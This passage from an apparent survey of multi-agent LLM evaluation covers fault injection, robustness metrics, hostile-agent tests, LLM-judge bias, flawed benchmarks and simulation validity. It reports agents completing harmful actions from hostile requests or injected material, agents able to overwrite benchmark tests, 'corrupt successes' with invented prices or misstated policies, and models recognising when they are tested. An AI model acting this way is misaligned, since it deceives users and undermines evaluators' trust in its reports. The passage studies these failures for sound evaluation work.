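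If a run ends at convergence, we can't tell whether the settled state lasts. The other three populations stopped after round 2, so we don't know whether they would have drifted back later. An evaluator could continue each run for a fixed number of rounds after it settles and report how many runs stay in the same state. Long runs can reveal problems that short ones miss. For example, agents in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* got worse over 40 episodes.

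Recovery needs a disturbance that ends. Suppose the login team succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes, in 50 of 100 while its tester is faulty, and in 74 of 100 after a working tester returns. The loss is 30 percentage points, and the share recovered is

(74 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 80 percent

The remaining loss might come from false notes the faulty tester left in the team's shared memory. An evaluator should also report how many episodes the team needed to recover. Most studies of faulty agents leave the fault in place until the episode ends, so they measure how well a group withstands a fault but not how well it recovers.

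### Inserting faults and computing the loss

Waiting for agents to fail on their own is slow, so evaluators use fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a known fault and compare the result with a clean run. The technique is standard for testing computer networks, but many designers of multi-agent systems give little thought to faults. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that designers considered fault tolerance in only 22.6 percent of the software engineering systems it reviewed.

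*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 types of fault and inserts them in three places. The table gives an example of each for the login repair.

| Where | Kinds of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Conflicting roles, vague or contradictory requests | The tester's instructions also tell it to act as the coder |
| Agents' outputs | False facts, missing details, lost memory, wrong or malformed tool calls | The plan no longer mentions missing passwords |
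| Message routing | Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | The coder receives the same report ten times |

Other studies also drop or delay messages. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can disrupt messages, model calls and tool calls. The tool records matching traces of runs with and without faults, but users have to compare them by hand.

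Jia and colleagues' robustness score is the share of tasks a system completed without the fault that it also completes with it:

robustness = tasks completed with the fault / tasks completed without it

If a team completes 80 tasks in clean runs and 60 of those same tasks when a fault is present, its robustness is 0.75 and its loss is 25 percent.

This calculation counts ordinary inconsistency as damage from the fault. Suppose a team has an 80 percent chance of success at every task. If it repeats the tasks it completed the first time, it will complete only about 80 percent of them again, so its robustness score will be about 0.8 even with no fault. A second set of fault-free runs would measure this inconsistency, but Jia and colleagues ran each task once. The problem could be serious for Camel, one of their three systems, which completed only 33 to 38 percent of its shopping tasks without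 any fault.

Some faults also change the task. If a request to sort data by revenue becomes a request to organise it "appropriately", a reasonable answer may not match the original request. That answer is scored as a failure, although the agents could not have known what the user wanted.

### Which groups contain a fault

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024, published 2025), Huang, Zhou and colleagues compared six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. By default, the second method altered a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message.

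| Structure | How agents communicate | Systems | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Some links go one way, some both ways | A debate with a judge, AgentVerse | 5.5 points |
| Flat | All links go both ways | Camel, SPP | 10.5 points |
| Linear | Each agent passes work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 points |

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical systems, but their comparison does not separate the effect of structure from other differences between the systems. In the debate, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so the judge also saw an answer from a sound agent. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and no other agent wrote a second version. Task is another confound, because one of the two linear systems handled only coding, where the average loss was 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation.

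*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers dropped, delayed or damaged messages in 15,882 runs. Success rates were 53.0 percent for the "flat" system, 3.3 percent for the sequential one and 3.2 percent for the hierarchical one.

The two studies use "flat" and "hierarchical" differently. Zhou and colleagues' flat system is a chain with one extra link, which sends the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision. Their hierarchical system has a supervisor and a single worker, so there is no second source. In both studies, the more robust groups had another way to obtain the information that the fault damaged. When evidence was lost on its way from the worker, the extra link raised success by about 66 percentage points. When the original request or an observation was lost earlier,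 the link changed success by less than one point, because the worker had nothing useful to send.

The size of the flat system's overall lead depends on which faults were tested. Five of the six faults behind the 53.0 percent figure affected the evidence on its way from the worker, where the flat system had a second route. The scoring rule also makes losses look larger, because on some tasks a correct answer counted as a failure if the evidence was missing.

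Agents can sometimes recover from a missing observation by looking again. In one set of website-administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues dropped an observation in 110 runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

*MAS-FIRE* reports that MetaGPT, whose agents share a pool of messages, kept more than 90 percent of its successes when important details went missing, while Camel kept about 67 percent. When plans were faulty, MetaGPT kept 44 to 56 percent, while Table-Critic, in which one agent checks answers and can send them back, kept more than 89 percent. But MetaGPT wrote code and Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

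Inserted errors can improve the result. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a checking agent noticed an inserted mistake and sent the code back, and the coder also corrected an older, unnoticed mistake. The largest gain was 12.1 percent, in a debate about which of two texts was better. That test had only 80 items, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

### Faults that nobody notices

Multi-agent systems can recover more easily from obvious faults than from subtle ones. In Huang and colleagues' coding tests, plausible code that did the wrong thing lowered performance more than code with invalid syntax. Adding more errors to a message sometimes raised the final score, because the other agents were more likely to notice them.

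Zhou and colleagues measured how often failures were silent, meaning that the run continued after the fault with no immediate sign of trouble before failing. Of the failures that followed a message with parts missing, 76.2 percent were silent, compared with none when the same kind of message did not arrive at all. The flat system's extra link mostly prevented visible failures, as silent failures were about as common in its runs (16.6 percent) as in the sequential system's (17.6 percent).

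*MAS-FIRE* uses three rates to measure how agents respond to a fault. Suppose evaluators insert a fault into each of 100 tasks. If the agents react to the fault in 80 tasks, the occurrence rate is 80/100. If they correct it in 60 of those 80, the local success rate is 60/80, and if they complete 48 of the 80, the final success rate is 48/80. The difference between the last two rates shows how often agents corrected the fault but still failed the task.

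These rates are useful only if a reaction means the agents noticed something. In one test, Jia and colleagues told the checking agent to trust whatever it received, then gave it faulty reasoning. They report an occurrence rate of 100 percent because, they say, changing an agent's instructions always triggers a response. But with GPT-5, the checker usually accepted the faulty reasoning without objection, so the rate does not measure detection here.

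In the same test, Table-Critic kept 70.6 percent of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3 percent with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 did better in clean runs. Jia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 following the bad instruction more strictly. When the fault was a false fact in MetaGPT's messages, GPT-5 was more robust, keeping 45.3 percent of its successes compared with 23.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3. A more capable model can therefore be better at spotting false statements but worse at resisting harmful instructions.

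### Tests with hostile agents

A faulty agent makes mistakes regardless of how the others respond, while a hostile one has a goal that conflicts with theirs. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, using 300 hostile cases and 100 harmless tasks. The hostility comes from the user's request, material the agents read, or one or more of the agents. The ten models tested, which include GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B, date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates below describe older systems.

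Each case ends in an immediate refusal, a delayed refusal, a failed attempt at the harmful action, or its completion. Hostile requests from users were the most effective, and in many set-ups agents completed the harmful action in more than 80 percent of cases. When the hostility came from material the agents read, the average completion rate was 27.4 percent with a central orchestrator and 56.4 percent when agents took turns in a fixed order.

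In cases with colluding agents, the completion rate for the harmful action was below 20 percent for all but one combination of model and set-up. This is weak evidence of safety, because no team under the central orchestrator refused in these cases. The teams tried to carry out the action and failed, so a more capable team might have succeeded.

Kavathekar and colleagues also combine safety and usefulness into one score. If S is the safety score and U the percentage of harmless tasks completed, their figures match the harmonic mean:

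combined score = 2SU / (S + U)

GPT-4 with the central orchestrator had a safety score (S) of 35.4 and a U of 69, for a combined score of 46.8. A team that refused everything would get a combined score of 0, because U would be 0. GPT-4's teams refused in only about 2 percent of hostile cases, far below their safety score of 35.4, so the safety score seems to give partial credit for failed attempts.

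The software that ran the agents could matter more than how the agents were arranged. With agents taking turns in a fixed order, Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of 13.9 in one software framework and 91.5 in another. The main results show that these teams were vulnerable, but without a single-agent baseline they don't show whether the teams were more vulnerable than one agent.

The extremist study tests whether a few hostile agents can change a whole population. In its simulated financial crisis, ordinary agents moved 2.79 points towards panic with one extremist among 104 agents, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. Chen and colleagues infer that one extremist already produces nearly the full effect, but agents discussing a banking crisis might also panic without any extremist. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it compares the final opinions with a survey taken before the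 discussion, not with the results of a discussion without extremists.

Its test of cooperation does have such a control. Agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and an agent that defected against a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got 0. When some agents always defected, GPT-5.5's cooperation rate fell from 95.4 to 83.0 percent and GLM-4.7's from 77.9 to 65.4 percent.

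Some of this fall is automatic, because the hostile agents never cooperate and their partners have reason to stop too. If there were five hostile agents, the study's default, and each had the average of six partners, about 60 of the population's 624 choices per round would be in games with a hostile agent. Even if both sides defected in all those games, GPT-5.5's overall rate would fall only to about 86 percent. Ordinary agents must therefore also have cooperated less with each other, in at most about 92 percent of their choices. The results are averages of three runs without margins of error, but they are better evidence that hostility spreads than the opinion scenarios.

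### The cost of checking

Checks can undo much of the damage from a faulty agent. Huang and colleagues let agents challenge each other's work and added an inspector that reviewed every message. In the Self-collaboration system, a faulty agent reduced the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3 percent, and the two checks together raised it to 75.0. They recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4 percent, which is the paper's headline figure. For errors inserted directly into messages, they recovered 93.2 percent of the loss.

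An inspector that reads every message uses tokens even when nothing is wrong. Zhou and colleagues reduced a similar overhead by having agents refetch evidence only after it failed a check. In runs without faults, this needed 13 to 15 percent fewer web requests than always refetching it, with the same success rate. But refetching could repair the damage only if a sound copy of the evidence was still available. When the same fault affected every route, none of the 18 protected runs succeeded.

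Checkers also make mistakes, and whether they help depends on how common faults are. Suppose a checker corrects 80 percent of faulty repairs but spoils 10 percent of good ones. If 30 of 100 repairs are faulty, it saves 24 and spoils 7. If only 10 are faulty, it saves 8 and spoils 9, so the team would do better without it. Huang and colleagues saw a small loss of this kind in Self-collaboration, whose score fell from 76.2 to 74.6 percent when agents could challenge each other and none was faulty. The difference is only two or three problems out of 164.

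The harm is greatest when the checkers overrule the only agent that is right. Reid and colleagues warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Ignoring any agent that disagrees with the majority protects the login team from a tester that invents faults, but also makes the team miss a real fault that only the tester has found. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes giving more weight to messages from agents with higher estimated confidence. This helps if confident agents are more accurate, but could make things worse if the faulty agent is confident.

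An evaluator can measure both effects by running the login team in two conditions. In the first, the tester reports a fault that does not exist. In the second, only the tester finds that the page accepts missing passwords. A good team rejects the first report and acts on the second. A majority vote treats both reports the same way, but rerunning the disputed test can show which one is true. The team must let the result settle the dispute. In Shu's panel of judges, the result counted as just one more vote.

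### What the three environments offer

ChatArena, AgentVerse and Sotopia can all run the same set-up more than once, but none has a standard measure of stability or robustness.

| What the evaluator needs | ChatArena | AgentVerse | Sotopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | User can reload a saved configuration | User can repeat the same benchmark problems | User can repeat the same fixed tasks |
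| Long runs | Until the game ends | Task-solving ends once the evaluator accepts the result | 20 turns, or 40 episodes in the lifelong version |
| Disturbances | User has to add them | User has to add them | User has to add them |

ChatArena is the easiest to disturb because every message passes through a shared pool. A user could write a rule that drops or delays some messages and compare the results with those of undisturbed games. The user would still need to define success, and a game such as chess ends too soon to show whether a convention among players lasts.

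AgentVerse is the only one of the three that Huang and colleagues tested with a faulty agent. It was one of the two hierarchical systems, which had the smallest average loss, and inserted errors improved its translations with both models. But those tests used adapted prompts and made only the solver faulty. They don't show what happens if a faulty evaluator accepts bad work, which could end the run at once.

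In Sotopia, an evaluator could replace one agent midway with a partner that breaks its promises, then measure how the other agent's goal and relationship scores change. In the lifelong version, the evaluator could also bring back the original partner in later episodes and test whether the other agent recovers. The standard version can't test whether an agreement lasts, because the episode can end once the buyer and the seller settle on $84 for the chair, and the judge can't assess whether the buyer pays.

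## Whether the scores can be trusted

Repeating a test shows how much its score varies, but a score can be wrong in the same way every time. For example, if the login team's tests check only that the page refuses empty and missing passwords, a page that refuses everybody would pass on every run. Scores can also mislead when an LLM judge makes mistakes, when agents break rules to reach the goal, when agents recognise that they are being tested, or when simulated people behave unlike real ones.

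### What sways an LLM judge

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to judge pairs of answers that differed only in some irrelevant way, so the right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge always prefers the longer or formatted answer.

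| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |

People also prefer formatted answers, but less strongly than most of the judges do. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer 57 percent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. This preference could distort comparisons between teams and single agents. If a team's last agent turns everyone's notes into a formatted report, a judge may prefer it to a single agent's plain prose with the same facts.

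The order of the answers hardly mattered, with a bias of at most 0.04, but Soumik measured this with two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests models that judge images as well as text, found that some judges changed their preference when two different answers swapped places.

The evidence on whether judges favour their own outputs is mixed. The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to favour them, but Soumik's judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better, which makes such results hard to interpret. Human ratings of the same texts would help to distinguish bias from a difference in quality.

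Better instructions make model judges agree with people somewhat more often. Soumik had judges score each answer against a rubric, reason step by step and see each pair of answers in both orders. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human verdicts in 71 percent of 400 comparisons, the best result in the study and 7.5 percentage points higher than with a simple prompt.

### Panels of judges and human raters

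Using several judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from or contradicted the other. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right in about 94 percent of cases. It was right in 72.0 percent, and the best single judge was right in 71.8 percent.

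If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli treated the majority of 100 human labels as correct and deliberately included many cases that people disagreed on. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) may also count reasonable disagreements as errors. It examined 84 errors by one automatic judge and found that three LLM judges repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. But of the 72 errors on items with several human raters, only five were on items where the raters were unanimous.

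A jury of language models can still agree with experts more closely than other people do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), such a jury scored medical diagnoses, as did a second group of human scorers. On one measure of agreement with the original expert panels, where 1 is perfect, the jury reached 0.52 to 0.68 and the second group 0.11 to 0.40. However, the second group scored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

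A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people do the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they were not rating at random, but the experts predicted those scores no better than the judge did.

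Pooling the ratings can hide such disagreements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, a judge compared with their pooled label often looks as good as a human rater or better. An evaluator should therefore report who the raters were and how well they agreed with one another.

Most of this evidence comes from short texts. A judge has much more to read in an episode with several agents, and the results in earlier sections are not reassuring. The ratings from Sotopia's judge had a correlation of only 0.22 with human ratings on secrets, and the judges in *MAESTRO* often disagreed about why a system had failed.

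### Benchmarks that accept wrong solutions

Automatic tests avoid the judge's biases but can have other flaws. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that passing the test shows the agent did the task.

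Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated the first condition and seven the second. All ten also had weaknesses in how they reported results.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 38% of requests are impossible, and leaving the database unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
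| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | Correctness is overstated by 31 points |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's success is understated by 28 points |

The idle agent scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, more than the 35 percent scored by an agent running on GPT-4o. The OSWorld result shows that a flawed benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are.

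Evaluators can find some of these flaws with little effort by testing the benchmark before they test any agents. An agent that does nothing should fail, and a program that carries out the known solution should pass. Checking surprising results also helps. Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut in the set-up of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, after one type of attack consistently passed in trial runs.

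Some newer benchmarks follow the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps agents away from the test data, has a separate agent calculate the scores and uses another to inspect every run for cheating.

### Corrupt success

A benchmark may correctly check the final state and still reward an agent that broke rules to reach it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a corrupt success. For example, an airline agent might make the right booking but quote an invented price or misstate the refund policy.

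Three models each attempted every τ-bench task four times, and GPT-5 then checked the traces. A success counted after this check only if the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

| Model and business | Reported success | Success without violations | Share of successes that fail |
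|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that failed the check and confirmed 94 to 95 percent of them as corrupt. Most of the reported violations were therefore real, but this does not show how many GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own episodes, so its 27 percent could be too low if it overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes.

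The share also depends on what counts as a violation. This check gives a misstatement the same weight as a forbidden refund. Yang and Shi's judge looked only for forbidden actions or offers and found them in just 6.5 percent of successful airline conversations, though they tested different models on a later version of the benchmark.

These were all single agents. The problem could easily be worse in a team where one agent makes promises to the customer and another has to carry them out.

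### One model writing every part

Social simulations can also succeed by a shortcut. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of simulating Sotopia's conversations. Either a single model wrote the whole dialogue knowing both characters' goals and secrets, or two agents talked to each other, each knowing only its own character's. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the exact figures are out of date.

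The single author reached a deal in 94 percent of bargaining conversations, compared with 30 percent for separate agents. In another task, two strangers had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The single author already knew the answer and first named the friend 13 percent of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39 percent for separate agents.

In a third version, separate agents could see each other's goals and secrets. They did about as well at finding the friend as the single model that wrote both characters, but not at bargaining. Hidden information therefore explains most of the difference in the first task. In bargaining, much of the difference seems to come from one model steering both characters towards a deal.

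When GPT-3.5 was trained on these scripted conversations and then run as a separate agent, its deal rate rose to 93 percent, but it was barely better at finding mutual friends. It had probably learned to agree rather than to bargain. Readers may not be able to tell from a published transcript whether it was scripted or produced by separate agents. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of one well-known simulation to find out.

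### Six principles for simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulation studies against six requirements.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds or traits | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from round to round | 83.5% |
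| Minimal control | Instructions do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | 36.1% |

At least 91.1 percent of the studies broke one or more of the principles, and only 2.4 percent clearly met all six. The figure for minimal control is uncertain because it relies on language models to classify instructions as too leading, and their classifications agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers (average kappa of 0.49).

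The researchers then repeated five experiments with the violations removed. In one, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias when they encountered fake news. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56 to 33 percent.

Another experiment tested whether friendships settle into balanced patterns, for example with two friends sharing an enemy. When agents saw a list of who liked whom, 61 percent of groups of three were balanced, compared with 34 percent when agents had to work this out from conversation. Agents also followed the majority less often when they had to discuss a question instead of reading how many others had chosen each answer. But friendships in a growing social network were still spread very unevenly.

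These experiments show that violating the principles can produce a result. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose five studies that broke the principles. Following the principles doesn't guarantee realism. People do show confirmation bias, so agents that aren't instructed to show it may resemble people less. But a simulation that needs this instruction can't show that the bias emerges from social interaction. The same is true of polarisation that researchers write into the personas.

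### Realistic individuals and realistic populations

A simulation can predict individuals as accurately as possible and still get the population wrong. Suppose each of 100 people has a 70 percent chance of supporting a proposal. A simulation that predicts everyone will support it will be correct for 70 people on average, which is the best possible result without more information, but its simulated population will be unanimous. If each agent instead supports the proposal with a probability of 70 percent, the simulated population will have about the right split, but the predictions will be correct for only 58 people on average (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

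Simulations of people can score well on accuracy without reproducing how much people differ. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes digital twins, which are agents built from individual people's survey answers. The twins reached 87.7 percent of the human ceiling for accuracy, but their answers varied much less than people's did. On new material, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.20. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) likewise found that independently simulated people cluster around the model's default answer.

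Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, argue that interaction between agents can make a model's flaws worse. If every agent leans slightly towards the same polite answer, each will receive that answer from the others and may move further towards it. The resulting consensus would look like the product of a social process, although it came from the model.

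A simulation that matches the behavior of a human group may still misrepresent its individual members. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents running on a Llama 4 model reproduced the overall pattern of cooperation in an experiment with people, but not the variety among individuals or how they made decisions. Such a simulation may forecast cooperation under similar conditions, but it is unreliable for predicting how people would respond if the incentives changed.

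Taillandier and colleagues propose testing whether the interaction matters by replacing the agents with ones that never communicate but choose each option equally often. If the population looks the same, the conversations do not explain the result.

### Agents that recognise the test

*The PIMMUR Principles* also measured how often models can identify what an experiment is testing from its instructions. Six 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, did so correctly in 65.2 percent of cases across the audited studies. The rate was 91 percent for games about public goods and shared resources, the category that includes GovSim's fishery.

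Older models had scored 50.8 percent in a pilot, but on only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of studies. The researchers also asked the models directly what the experiment was about, so the results show what models can recognise when asked, not how often they notice unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The friendship experiment is some evidence that they do, since agents often cited the theory of balanced relationships while deciding whom to like.

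An agent's recognition that it is being tested does little to undermine the score when the result is a working program. A login page that rejects missing passwords will do so whether or not the coder knew about the test, provided that the agents cannot tamper with the tests. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of cooperation, honesty or collusion, because evaluators want to measure the behaviour itself. An agent that takes a fair share of fish because it recognises a famous dilemma might take more than its share in an unfamiliar business deal, and evaluators could not tell this from the fishery's catch records.

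Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by changing the story and avoiding direct questions about the behaviour they are studying. *The PIMMUR Principles* also suggests using models trained only on historical texts, which could not include accounts of later experiments. Such models might be poor substitutes for the systems companies use.

### When imperfect scores still rank systems correctly

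One reply to all these problems is that a score can be wrong and still show which system is better. Suppose a system truly succeeds at a share p of tasks and the benchmark also accepts a share f of its failures. Its reported success is

p + f(1 − p)

If f is below 1 and the same for every system, the benchmark still ranks the systems correctly, although it overstates their success and understates the differences between them.

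The ranking of models can change when a benchmark accepts a larger share of one model's failures than another's. If we treat Cao and colleagues' check as correct, τ-bench accepted 62 percent of Mistral's failures in the retail domain but only 47 percent of Kimi's. Mistral therefore led Kimi on reported success, by 68 to 61 percent, but trailed on success without violations, by 16 to 27 percent. GPT-5 came first on both measures. In the airline domain, all three models ranked in the same order on both measures.

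The reply is strongest when the systems differ a lot and the errors affect them similarly. The medical jury, for example, closely matched the expert panels' rankings. The reply is weaker when one system writes in a style the judge prefers, when the judge belongs to the same model family as one competitor, or when some agents recognise that they are being tested more often than others do.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that simulations with typical scores often reproduced the direction of an effect but not its size, or made the simulated people too similar to one another. A simulation that gets only the direction right might show which of two warnings works better, but not whether the improvement is large enough to be worth making.

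A ranking is also not enough to decide whether a system is safe to use. GPT-5 was the best of the three models in retail, but it completed only 24 percent of tasks without violations in all four attempts. A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds needs to know that figure, even if every other model scores lower.

An evaluator can check whether a ranking is likely to hold by having people score a sample of episodes from each system and comparing the judge's average error across systems. Sotopia's judge, for example, overrated the small model trained on its ratings more than it overrated GPT-4, which nearly erased GPT-4's lead in the judge's scores.
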